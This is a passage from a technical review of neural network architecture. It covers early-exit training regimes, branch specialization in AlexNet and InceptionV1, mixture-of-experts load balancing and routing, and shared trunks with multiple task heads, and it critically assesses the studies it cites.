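$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{w^2}{0.1^2}\right).$$

With $w = 1$ and $v = 1$, the estimate is 3.3 bits. With $w = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, it is 6.6 bits, although every output is unchanged. An exit could therefore raise the estimate for an early layer merely by making that layer's activations larger.

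One remedy is to make noise part of the network. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* adds noise to every hidden unit during training and use, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. On MNIST, networks with small amounts of noise made about 50 errors, the same as without noise. The paper also follows a single noisy tanh unit that learns to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. While the noise is too weak to blur any of the four outputs together, the unit carries 2 bits. As the weight grows, the three inputs of the first class merge one after another, and the information falls to 1.5 and then 0.81 bits. With much stronger noise, those three are indistinguishable from the start, so the information rises as the two classes move apart. The result still depends on the amount of noise, and *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural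 Networks* (2023) regards estimates for networks with additive noise as a geometric picture too.

Another remedy is to restrict each activation to a few values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes the mutual information exactly in such quantized networks. This works best for small layers, because in a wide layer almost every input produces its own activation pattern even at low precision. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* tested an MNIST network in which only two bins per unit gave nearly all of 10,000 images separate patterns.

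Information about the label does not have this problem, because a label with finitely many classes has finite entropy. Geiger considers estimates of it reasonable with enough data and a suitable bin size. Estimates of $I(X;Z)$ can still describe the geometry of the activations if one knows how the estimator works. Interpreted this way, the result of Kubaty and colleagues suggests that exits spread the activations for different images further apart in the early layers and pack them more tightly in the last ones. This is plausible because early exits need classes to be separable sooner, but a change in the scale of the activations could produce the same estimates. Repeating the measurement on activations rescaled to a common size would help distinguish these explanations.

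### How large the exits are and where they sit

The best size for an exit depends on whether the trunk can adapt to it. Kubaty and colleagues tested three sizes on a ViT-T trained on TinyImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy at 25 and 100 per cent of the trunk's computation.

| Exit | Disjoint | Joint | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 26.35 / 56.72 | 42.47 / 56.03 | 44.03 / 60.28 |
| Two layers, 1,024 units | 33.85 / 56.72 | 45.59 / 57.66 | 44.92 / 59.22 |
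| Two layers, 2,048 units | 33.96 / 56.72 | 43.60 / 57.00 | 44.61 / 60.15 |

With a frozen trunk (disjoint training), larger exits raised accuracy by more than seven points at the small budget. A frozen trunk can't adapt its activations to suit a simple exit, so the exit has to do more of the processing. With mixed training, larger exits added less than one point at the small budget and reduced accuracy at the full one. Joint training improved with larger exits on this data set, but on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they reduced its accuracy at every budget. They also hurt mixed training on Imagenette, while disjoint training still gained 1.5 to 1.8 points at the small budget.

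Placement mattered as well. The next table gives accuracy at the full budget for a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet.

| Position of the exits | Joint (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every block | 65.59 | 67.35 |
| Every second block | 65.38 | 67.33 |
| Every third block | 67.21 | 66.71 |
| Every fourth block | 66.27 | 67.14 |
| Every fifth block | 65.79 | 67.40 |
| Mostly early blocks | 64.93 | 66.27 |
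| Mostly late blocks | 65.42 | 67.47 |

Joint training beat mixed training at the full budget only when exits were placed at every third block, and with that spacing it also won at the 50 and 75 per cent budgets. Nothing about that spacing explains why its result should differ from those for every second or every fourth block. The lead is half a point, and the standard deviation between joint runs in the main experiment was 0.75, so chance is a likely explanation. Crowding the exits into the early blocks gave the lowest final accuracy in both regimes, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that early classifiers harmed their residual network.

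### Adding exits one at a time

Designers can also add the exits in sequence. In branch-wise training, each exit trains only its own section of the trunk, which is then frozen. This is close to greedy local learning and had a similar weakness. A ViT-T on CIFAR-100 reached only 34.51 per cent accuracy at the full budget, compared with 66.49 per cent for joint training. Separate training also adds exits from the input upwards, but retrains the earlier ones along with each new one. At a quarter of the computation, it gave a ResNet-34 the highest accuracy of seven regimes (66.25 per cent), but at the full budget it was less accurate than joint training.

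The reverse order favours the last classifier. In mixed-gradual training, the last exit trains first and the shallower ones join one by one. Compared with mixed training, this raised full-budget accuracy from 70.25 to 71.60 per cent for the ViT-T, but lowered accuracy from 85.25 to 81.35 per cent on a text classification task.

When exits arrive from shallow to deep, each new one changes layers on which the earlier exits depend. Zniber, Karrakchou and Ghogho (2026), in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Sequentially Trained Early-Exiting Neural Networks*, borrow two protections from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. They first train the trunk on the last classifier's loss, then add the exits. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important weights. For a new exit $\mu$, the penalty is

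$$R_{\text{EWC}} = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{\nu<\mu} F_k^{(\nu)}\Big)\,(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2 ,$$

where $\theta_k^*$ is the value of weight $k$ before the new exit arrived. Its importance $F_k^{(\nu)}$ to an earlier exit $\nu$ is the average squared derivative of the log-probability that this exit gives to the correct class. Learning without forgetting lets the weights move freely and instead penalizes changes in the earlier exits' predictions:

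$$R_{\text{LwF}} = \sum_{\nu<\mu} \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y_\nu \,\Vert\, \hat y_\nu^*\big).$$

Here $\hat y_\nu^*$ is the earlier exit's prediction before the change, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal.

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34 trained with the second penalty reached 70.71 per cent accuracy at a quarter of the computation, compared with 66.25 for separate training and 62.84 for joint training. At the full budget it reached 73.55, slightly below joint training at 74.17. Zniber and colleagues leave out mixed training, the most natural comparison because it also begins by training the trunk alone. In the experiments of Kubaty and colleagues, from which they took their baselines, mixed training reached 62.24 per cent at the small budget and 75.88 at the full one. The penalties thus greatly improve accuracy at the early exits but reduce it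 at the last.

Tests on MSDNet, the multi-scale network of Huang and colleagues, distinguish the effect of the penalty from that of the pretrained trunk. Without pretraining, the second penalty gave 67.49 per cent at the small budget, compared with 64.90 for separate training. At the full budget it gave 68.67, slightly less than the 69.21 for separate training, but adding pretraining raised it to 72.85. The penalty therefore helped the early exits, while the gain at the full budget came from the pretrained trunk.

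### Weighting each exit by example

The confidence-based weights of Mokssit and colleagues bring training closer to the way the network runs. In the strict version, a deeper exit's weight on example $i$ is a product with one factor for each earlier exit $e'$: 0 if that exit is both right and confident enough, and 1 otherwise. The gradual version replaces each factor with

$$r_{e'}^{(i)} = 1 - \sigma\big(s_{e'}^{(i)} - \tau\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

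where $s_{e'}^{(i)}$ is the exit's confidence and $\tau$ is the confidence threshold. The paper describes this factor as close to 1 for uncertain predictions and close to 0 for confident ones. But confidence and threshold both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is too small for that. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.9, the factor can only vary from 0.69 to 0.48. The formula also ignores whether the prediction is correct. Much of the gradual version's effect may therefore come from giving deeper exits a lower weight on every example, which fixed weights can do as well.

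On Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small images of clothing, the gradual version had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 91.5 per cent and sent 48.9 per cent of images to the last exit. A network with tuned fixed weights scored 89 per cent and sent 60.4 per cent of images there. ClassyNet, which assigns groups of classes to particular exits, scored 94 per cent and sent 41.7 per cent to the last exit, although almost no images left at the first. Weighting by example was therefore not the best method on this data set, since ClassyNet scored higher with nearly the same average exit position as the gradual version.

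### Early exits as an optimal-control problem

Why should an exit halfway through a deep network work well at all? Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, give a mathematical answer for residual networks. Optimal control studies how to steer a system over a series of steps at the lowest total cost. In their account the activations are the state of the system, each block is a step, and the weights are the controls. The exits' losses are costs along the way, and the final loss is the cost at the end:

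$$J_N = \gamma \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} L_k + L_N ,$$

where $N$ is the number of blocks, $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of blocks with exits and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the exits. In many such problems the best route spends most of its steps near one favourable state, however long the journey. Control theorists call this the turnpike phenomenon, after the motorway that a driver joins for the long middle part of a trip.

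The result rests on two assumptions. One is that some infinitely deep network exists whose exits have training losses of at most $\beta\rho^k$ after block $k$, with $\beta > 0$ and $0 \le \rho < 1$. The other is that training brings $J_N$ to within a fixed amount $\delta$ of its lowest possible value. The proof takes three steps:

1. Cut the infinitely deep network off after $N$ blocks. Its exits' losses add up to at most $\beta/(1-\rho)$, the sum of a geometric series, and its final loss is at most $\beta$.
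2. The trained network can't be worse than this by more than $\delta$, so $J_N \le \bar J = \gamma\beta/(1-\rho) + \beta + \delta$.
3. Every exit with a loss above $\varepsilon$ adds more than $\gamma\varepsilon$ to $J_N$. Hence at most $\bar J/(\gamma\varepsilon)$ exits can have such a loss.

The limit does not depend on $N$, so adding blocks adds exits with low loss while the number with high loss stays bounded. Another theorem shows that, with a suitable confidence threshold, every training example leaves after a bounded number of exits, and every example that leaves before the end receives the correct label.

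The bound can be very loose. If $\beta = 2.3$, roughly the loss from guessing among ten classes, with $\rho = 0.8$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, then $\bar J$ is 13.8 and up to 138 exits may have a loss above 0.1. The bound therefore rules out nothing for a network with 54 blocks, even though the assumed infinite network gets below 0.1 after 15. The first assumption also requires that such an infinite network exists, which Püttschneider and colleagues prove only for fully connected residual networks with ReLU, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to satisfy the second assumption.

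Their experiments show a more regular pattern than the bound requires. In residual networks with 18, 36 and 54 blocks, with trunk and exits trained jointly on CIFAR-10, loss changed with depth in a similar way, and training accuracy levelled off within 30 blocks. The number of exits above a given loss was stable for $\gamma$ of 0.2 or more and rose sharply as $\gamma$ approached zero, as the formula suggests.

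The guarantees cover only training data. On test images, accuracy also levelled off, but the loss fell and then rose with depth because the networks became more confident in their wrong answers. The theorem also applies to any network close enough to the minimum of $J_N$, whether its training was joint or mixed, so it can't explain why mixed training usually gives the better last classifier.

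## How parallel branches come to specialize

Parallel branches inside a network usually have no loss of their own, unlike exits, whose losses determine what they learn to predict. The branches' outputs join before they reach a head, so the training objective doesn't assign edges to one branch and colours to another. Even so, related features often cluster in one branch. *Branch Specialization*, by Voss and colleagues, gave this clustering its name.

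### From AlexNet to InceptionV1

The earliest known example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches so that the network could train on two graphics processors. The branches exchanged no information until they rejoined after the second layer. After training, one branch's first layer contained mostly black-and-white edge filters, while the other's contained mostly detectors for broad patches of colour.

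The same division appears whenever someone retrains AlexNet, although the random starting weights determine which branch specializes in colour. Voss and colleagues report that it also appears in other networks whose first layers have two branches, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Specialization is less clear in AlexNet's later layers, which contain dozens of small clusters of related units that are hard to tell apart from chance patterns.

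Researchers have made more precise counts in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, by studying its individual units. They call its first two Inception modules mixed3a and mixed3b. In mixed3a, all nine units that distinguish black-and-white regions from coloured ones are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which has only 32 of the module's 256 units. In mixed3b, all 30 units that respond to curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the module's 480 units.

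Suppose each of these units had landed in a branch at random, with a chance proportional to the branch's size. The probabilities of the two results would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{9} \approx \frac{1}{1.3\times 10^{8}}, \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{30} \approx \frac{1}{9.3\times 10^{20}}.$$

The exact odds are even longer, because each unit that lands in the branch leaves one place fewer for the next.

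These figures rule out random placement, but they don't account for two problems. First, the researchers grouped the units after looking at them and reported the most striking groups. If they had effectively chosen among 1,000 possible groupings and four branches, the chance of finding a result like the first would rise to at most about 1 in 34,000, which is still small, and the second result would still be too unlikely to attribute to chance. Second, and more important, "curve-related" has no sharp boundary, so someone who knows which branch a unit belongs to may classify it to fit the pattern. Having people classify the units without knowing their branches would avoid this.

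Second, the branches have different filter sizes. A 5×5 filter covers a larger patch than a 3×3 filter, so it may be better at detecting curves. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If filter size explained everything, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curve detectors and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does. This compares only two modules, which also differ in depth. AlexNet is better evidence because its two branches had filters of the same size.

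### Feedback, gradients and a split that was already there

Voss and colleagues suggest that specialization grows through feedback between the two layers of a branch. If the first layer of one branch happens to start with slightly more edge filters than the first layer of the other, its second layer can build contours and textures more easily than colour features, so training pushes it towards contours and textures. The gradients from that second layer then favour still more edge filters in the first. The same process can work inside an Inception module. All 32 output units of mixed3a's 5×5 branch draw on the same 16 reduced channels, so units that need similar inputs can share them.

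Brokman and Gilboa propose a different mechanism, which doesn't require two layers. In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022), they study networks whose output is a sum of branches with identical structure but different random starting weights,

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} v_k(x).$$

For the weights $\theta_k$ of branch $k$, the gradient is a product of two factors:

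$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}.$$

The first factor depends on how strongly this branch responds to changes in its weights. The second is the same for every branch and becomes zero once the branches together have solved an example.

A short calculation shows why this leads to a division of labour. With a single output, a squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ and a small step size $\eta$, one update on an example changes the output of branch $k$ by about

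$$\Delta v_k \approx \eta\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \theta_k} \right\rVert^2 (y - f).$$

Each branch's share of the correction is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. If one branch has a gradient of length 1 on an example and another has a gradient of length 0.1, the first makes 99 per cent of the correction. Once the error is gone, the example no longer trains the second branch, which can remain almost inactive on it. Small differences between branches at the start can therefore lead to lasting specialization.

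The experiments fit this account. In one, each branch was a single unit and the network had to fit four points. As the researchers added more branches, the number that contributed noticeably hardly changed. For CIFAR-10, they summed 16 small residual networks with about 80,000 weights each. Some branches became important for particular classes and others contributed almost nothing. Branches also specialized within classes. The images that one branch classified most confidently tended to be close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, while another branch's tended to show whole animals. Those examples came from the top 2 per cent by confidence, so they don't show how a branch handles a typical image.

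Brokman and Gilboa also examine whether the branches interfere with each other during training. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, shows how a change in one weight alters the gradient of another. For two weights in different branches and a squared loss on one example, its entry is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_k\, \partial w_l} = \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w_k}\,\frac{\partial v_l}{\partial w_l},$$

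which is zero if either branch is insensitive to its weight on that example. In the trained CIFAR-10 network, the Hessian of the first-layer weights was indeed close to zero outside 16 blocks, one for each branch. The researchers conjecture that each branch therefore settles into its own minimum without disturbing the others. But their argument assumes that the gradient vanishes on every training example separately. Ordinary training only needs the average gradient to vanish, and the gradients of different examples can cancel.

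Single units specialized in these experiments, so feedback between two halves of a branch can't be necessary for specialization, although it may strengthen it. Neither mechanism explains why AlexNet divides the work the same way every time, since identical branches with random starting weights should divide the work but could do so differently in each run.

Voss and colleagues looked for the answer in networks without branches in their first layers. Their hypothesis is that colour features and edge filters already connect to mostly separate sets of units in the next layer, and that branches make this existing split visible. To test it, they took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers and applied a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size. Take a layer with four units connected to another with four,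 where the weights have the absolute values

$$|W| = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.9 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.9 & 0.9 & 0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.9 & 0.9\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.9 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is its average of 0.5 plus a single pattern, $0.4\,uu^\top$ with $u = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. The signs in $u$ divide the units into two groups that connect mostly among themselves.

In InceptionV1, the largest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to follow frequency, or how finely a filter's stripes are spaced. The colour split also appeared in a version trained on photographs of places. If the hypothesis is right, a layer with more than two branches should divide by frequency as well as colour. The researchers trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, and its filters divided roughly this way. One branch had fine black-and-white filters, another had medium-frequency,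 mostly black-and-white ones, a third had medium-frequency colour filters, and the fourth had broad colour patches.

This prediction is the best support for the idea, because the researchers derived it before they trained the network. However, they show only one such network, and the decomposition by itself shows how units tend to connect, which doesn't establish that a network could be cut in two there without loss.

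The idea of specialization also extends to the blocks of residual networks. In very deep networks such as the 152-layer ResNet, Voss and colleagues typically see residual blocks specialize, perhaps because a block's exact depth matters little there. They give no counts. If they are right, the units inside the blocks should be easier to interpret than the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of all the blocks.

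### What sparse autoencoders changed

All of these counts treat each feature as carried by a single unit. But many units respond to several unrelated things, and a network can also represent one feature with a combination of units, which researchers call superposition. A feature might therefore be spread across several branches even if no single unit reveals it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such combinations. It rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as

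$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where each direction $d_i$ is a candidate feature and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present. There are several times as many features as units, but training penalizes their activity so that only a few are active for any input. The entries of $d_i$ show which units carry the feature, and therefore which branches.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) first trained an autoencoder on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b alone, expecting each feature to be in the branch with the most suitable filter size. The autoencoder found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered, and it found separate features for two different curves that had activated the same unit. These results can't show that curve detectors are specific to the 5×5 branch, because the autoencoder received activations only from that branch.

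A second autoencoder, trained on all the branches of mixed3b together, tested this. No feature was entirely on the 5×5 branch, but some had as much as 80 per cent of their positive weight there. Others had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread across branches. The features most concentrated on the 5×5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors, which agrees with the earlier count. Preliminary results for mixed4e looked similar, but in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were concentrated on the 5×5 branch.

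Curve detectors cluster in one branch, but they seem to be an unusually clear case of specialization. Gorton calls the work a very early report and acknowledges that superposition across branches was much more common than expected.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained one autoencoder on each module from mixed4a to mixed4e, in the middle of the network. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features for each input and set the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activity. In his examples, the 5×5 branch of mixed4a specializes in complex shapes, and the 5×5 branch of mixed4b specializes in animals facing a certain way or standing in a certain part of the picture. Mixed4c has a mixture of poses and more general animal features, while mixed4d and mixed4e have features for particular kinds of animal, especially dogs. In mixed4d,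 the 1×1 branch contributes much of the weight of the colour features.

He also traced one chain of features. Two features in mixed4b, for animals facing left and right, feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Each of these features gets its largest contribution from a 5×5 branch.

This evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the counts for mixed3a and mixed3b. Bozoukov chose examples and did not classify all the features, so we don't know how many animal features the other branches carry. Animal features would be common in any branch, because ImageNet contains many animals and the autoencoders trained on the ten positions with the strongest activations in each image, which probably fall on the main object. His other evidence that the modules are similar is that their features form similar rings in two-dimensional maps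 of mixed4b and mixed4c, but the mapping method can distort shapes.

The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the reported percentages could be shares of summed weight or ratios of vector lengths. The feature for animal faces has about 40 per cent of its norm on the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, which has 64 of the module's 512 units. A feature spread evenly over all the units would have 12.5 per cent of its summed weight on that branch, but its ratio of vector lengths would be $\sqrt{64/512}$, or 35 per cent. If the 40 per cent is a ratio of vector lengths, the feature is hardly concentrated at all. Gorton's most concentrated features, in mixed3b, would still stand out by that measure, at about 80 per cent compared with 45 per cent for an even spread.

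If the 5×5 branches of successive modules specialize in similar features, that would strengthen the case that filter size is a cause of specialization. Every branch receives the whole output of the previous module, so the 5×5 branches have no special connection to one another and mainly share their filter size. Retraining InceptionV1 with equal filter sizes in all branches would be a more direct test.

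### Branches chosen by a router

In the networks above, every branch processes every input. A mixture-of-experts layer, common in large language models, replaces the feedforward module of a transformer block with $N$ parallel ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small linear layer, the router, turns the activations $h$ of a token into one score per expert. The layer then adds up the outputs of the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

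$$s = \operatorname{softmax}(Rh), \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} s_i\, E_i(h).$$

The model can therefore have many more weights without using all of them for every token.

The router makes the division of labour explicit, but it also introduces a risk. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early on gets more training, becomes more useful and attracts still more tokens. The others receive little training and may stop being used. Designers commonly counter this with an auxiliary loss that acts on the router and has no head of its own. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the usual form as

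$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average score that the router gives it. Training adds this to the main loss with a small weight.

Take four experts, with each token going to one of them. Suppose the first expert receives 70 per cent of the tokens and the others 10 per cent each, with average scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Then

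$$L_{\text{balance}} = 4\,(0.7 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.2) = 4 \times 0.34 = 1.36.$$

With perfect balance, all the shares and scores are 0.25 and the loss is 1.

*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes that perfect balance does not quite minimize the load-balancing loss. With two experts, if 60 per cent of the tokens have scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and the rest have 0 and 1, the first expert receives 60 per cent of the tokens but has an average score of only 0.306. The loss is then $2\,(0.6 \times 0.306 + 0.4 \times 0.694) = 0.92$, compared with 1 at perfect balance. It can fall below 1 because an expert can receive many tokens by narrow margins without having a high average score.

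The shares $f_i$ come from counting, so they have no useful gradient, and the loss trains the router only through the scores. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, work out the gradient at the router's logits $z$. For one token in a batch of $T$ it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{s_k}{T}\Big(N f_k - \sum_i s_i N f_i\Big).$$

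In the example with four experts, a token with the average scores receives a gradient of (0.576, −0.192, −0.192, −0.192) divided by $T$, so a training step lowers the first expert's score and raises the others. The formula does not depend on which expert would process the token best, so two tokens with the same scores receive the same gradient even if one belongs with the first expert and the other does not.

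The gradient of the main loss may oppose that of the balancing loss, which is another case of gradient conflict. Where the two gradients cancel, some imbalance remains. Hou and Yurtsever show that this imbalance shrinks in inverse proportion to the weight on the balancing loss but never reaches zero. When they trained an existing model, OLMoE, further on code, raising that weight from 0.01 to 4 nearly removed the imbalance but also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 51 to 42 per cent.

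### Balance within a few texts or across many

How much the balancing loss interferes with specialization depends on which tokens it counts together. Large models train on many processors, and each processor handles a micro-batch of only a few texts, often from the same domain. Most software computed the loss within each micro-batch and averaged the results.

Suppose a router sends all code to one of two experts and all prose to the other. In a micro-batch of code, the first expert has a share and score of 1, so the loss is $2 \times 1 = 2$, the worst possible value. A micro-batch of prose also gives 2, so the average loss is 2. Averaging the shares and scores over both micro-batches before computing the loss instead makes them all 0.5, which gives a loss of 1, the value for a balanced router.

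Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, measured how much this matters by sharing the counts $f_i$ between processors so that the loss covered many more texts. The table gives the resulting perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy per token; lower is better).

| Total weights | Training tokens | Few texts | Many texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 8.167 (4 texts) | 8.038 (512 texts) |
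| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 7.347 (4) | 7.198 (512) |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 5.778 (16) | 5.603 (512) |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 5.862 (8) | 5.779 (128) |

The experts also specialized more when load was balanced over the wider scope. When it was balanced within micro-batches, the experts were used in nearly the same proportions across domains, and none was chosen for more than 15 per cent of the tokens in any domain shown. With the wider scope, many experts were each chosen for more than 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, while code used almost entirely different ones.

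Counting more tokens also reduces noise, which could explain the improvement even if domains played no part. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the shares from a random sample of tokens drawn from the whole batch but no larger than a micro-batch. In the first setting of the table, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost as good as the full count, so the improvement came mainly from the variety of the tokens rather than their number. Reducing the loss weight did not give the same improvement. With balance over four texts, lowering the weight from 0.008 to 0.004 and 0.001 gave perplexities of 8.154 and 8.159.

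Balancing over more texts also helped less when it began partway through training. In one series of runs with the smallest model, balancing over two texts throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and balancing over 512 throughout gave 7.199. Switching from two to 512 after a tenth of the training gave 7.283. The router's division of inputs among experts seems to form early, and relaxing the constraint later doesn't fully undo it. Balancing over more texts also slows training, because individual processors may have unevenly loaded experts. Each step took 5.8 per cent longer for the largest model, or 2.6 per cent longer with a very small additional loss on each micro-batch.

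Qiu and colleagues measure specialization by how often the router selects each expert in each domain. This shows how the router divides inputs among the experts, but not whether the experts have learned different functions, and they acknowledge that they didn't test specialization more rigorously.

### Balancing without a loss

Another method removes the balancing loss altogether. It adds a bias $u_i$ to each expert's score when the router selects experts, but not when the layer weights their outputs. After each step, the bias of every expert moves by a fixed amount $\eta$:

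$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(r - L_i),$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens the expert received and $r$ is an equal share. No gradient passes through the bias, so the main loss alone trains the router and the trunk. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use this method, while Qwen3 uses a balancing loss over the whole batch. The paper credits the bias with giving experts the most freedom to specialize.

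Scope still matters when the loss is removed. Qiu and colleagues also tried the bias method with the smallest model, which had a perplexity of 8.521 when the method counted tokens over four texts and 8.080 when it counted them over 512. Both results are slightly worse than those of the balancing loss at the same scope, though the two methods also computed the router's scores differently.

Hou and Yurtsever measured the effect on specialization directly, as the mutual information between a text's domain and the expert the router selects. This is zero if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions, and its maximum with seven equally common domains is $\ln 7$, or about 1.95 nats. They trained OLMoE further on a mixture of domains and then on code alone. They also tested their own version of the bias method, which changes the bias in proportion to an expert's shortfall instead of by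 a fixed amount. Excess load in the table is how far the busiest expert exceeds an equal share, so 1 means twice that share.

| Balancing method | Excess load, mixture | Information, mixture | Excess load, code | Information, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.71 | 0.143 |
| Loss with weight 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.42 | 0.114 |
| Bias, fixed steps | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.51 | 0.077 |
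| Bias, proportional steps | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 0.077 |

On the mixture, either bias method balanced the load much better than the loss did and lost practically no information. On code, the bias methods roughly halved the information, as expected, since balancing a single domain means spreading it over all the experts. The loss's apparent advantage in preserving information on code arises only because it left the load far more uneven. When the researchers raised its weight to 0.4, the load was still less balanced than with either bias method and the router retained less information.

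Much of the specialization remained in the router. When Hou and Yurtsever set the fixed-step bias to zero after training on code, the information rose from 0.077 to 0.125 and the perplexity of both bias-trained models improved, but the imbalance returned. The bias had mostly overridden the router's preferences, whereas the loss had changed the router's weights. Even without balancing, the measured information was only about 7 per cent of its maximum, so the domain of a text has limited influence on which experts process it in this model.

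Balancing without a loss doesn't work equally well everywhere. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), switching on the bias mechanism made the load much more uneven as the number of experts grew, the opposite of what Hou and Yurtsever found. The two studies used different models and settings, so the step size of the bias may need adjusting to the number of experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that removing the loss without a replacement made training more erratic in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, but training stayed smooth in a variant that restricts the paths tokens can take through successive layers.

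### What experts specialize in

Researchers disagree about whether experts correspond to subjects such as law or mathematics. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three models on questions from nine domains and found a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer that ranked near the top in almost every domain. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. Suppressing the committee in any one of the three layers reported as representative reduced accuracy from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent.

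Both results need a control. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare them with the effect of suppressing random experts or equally busy ones. Removing any four busy experts might do similar damage. The routing weights also came, by default, from the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject, so the last token may go to the same experts for that reason alone. Such extreme concentration would be surprising over ordinary text in models trained to balance their load.

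*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It ranks experts by their response to tokens typical of a domain and activates the top-ranked one. In ten models, activating a single mathematics expert improved results on mathematics questions by 3 to 45 per cent. This shows that the router had been underusing an expert that is useful for mathematics, but the expert may be useful for other subjects too. The two findings are compatible if a few experts handle what all texts share, such as grammar, and others handle narrower material.

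A simpler account is that the router, being a linear map, gives similar scores to tokens with similar activations and so sends them to similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) confirmed this in five models in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, for instance, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a programming context. The overlap fell in later layers, where the activations depend more on context. On this view, experts divide up the trunk's representation, so they match human categories only where the representation does.

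In the same paper, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain how a balancing loss can suppress such a division. Each token's activations can be written as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens in the batch and $\xi_i$ varies. The common part adds the same vector $R\mu$ to every token's logits. If $R\mu = (2, 0, 0, 0)$, this pushes every token toward the first expert, whereas $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ has no effect because only differences between logits matter. They prove, for a simplified loss and small logits, that near-perfect balance requires the entries of $R\mu$ to be equal, so the common part cannot affect routing.

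This fits the results on batch scope. In a micro-batch that contains only code, the common part includes whatever distinguishes code from other text. Balancing each micro-batch separately therefore trains the router to ignore the direction that would let it send code to its own experts. In a varied batch, tokens differ along that direction, so the router can still use it.

The evidence from finished models is less conclusive. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the activations of different tokens become more alike with depth, and the router suppresses their common direction. In Trinity-Mini, which was trained without the loss, the router does not suppress it. But Trinity-Mini was also trained with a different optimizer, and its activations do not become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. Training one model twice, with and without the loss, would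 show whether the loss causes the suppression.

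## Heads for different tasks on one trunk

Nobody assigns colours to a branch of AlexNet or mathematics to an expert, but an output head has a task from the start. When heads on the same trunk answer different questions, the trunk has to carry whatever any of them needs, and each head can disregard the rest. Take a linear head that computes $v = w \cdot h$ from the trunk's activations $h$. Its loss sends back the gradient

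$$\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial v}\, w,$$

which always points along $w$ or directly against it. Activity perpendicular to $w$ doesn't affect this head's output and receives no gradient from its loss at that layer, so another head can use it freely.

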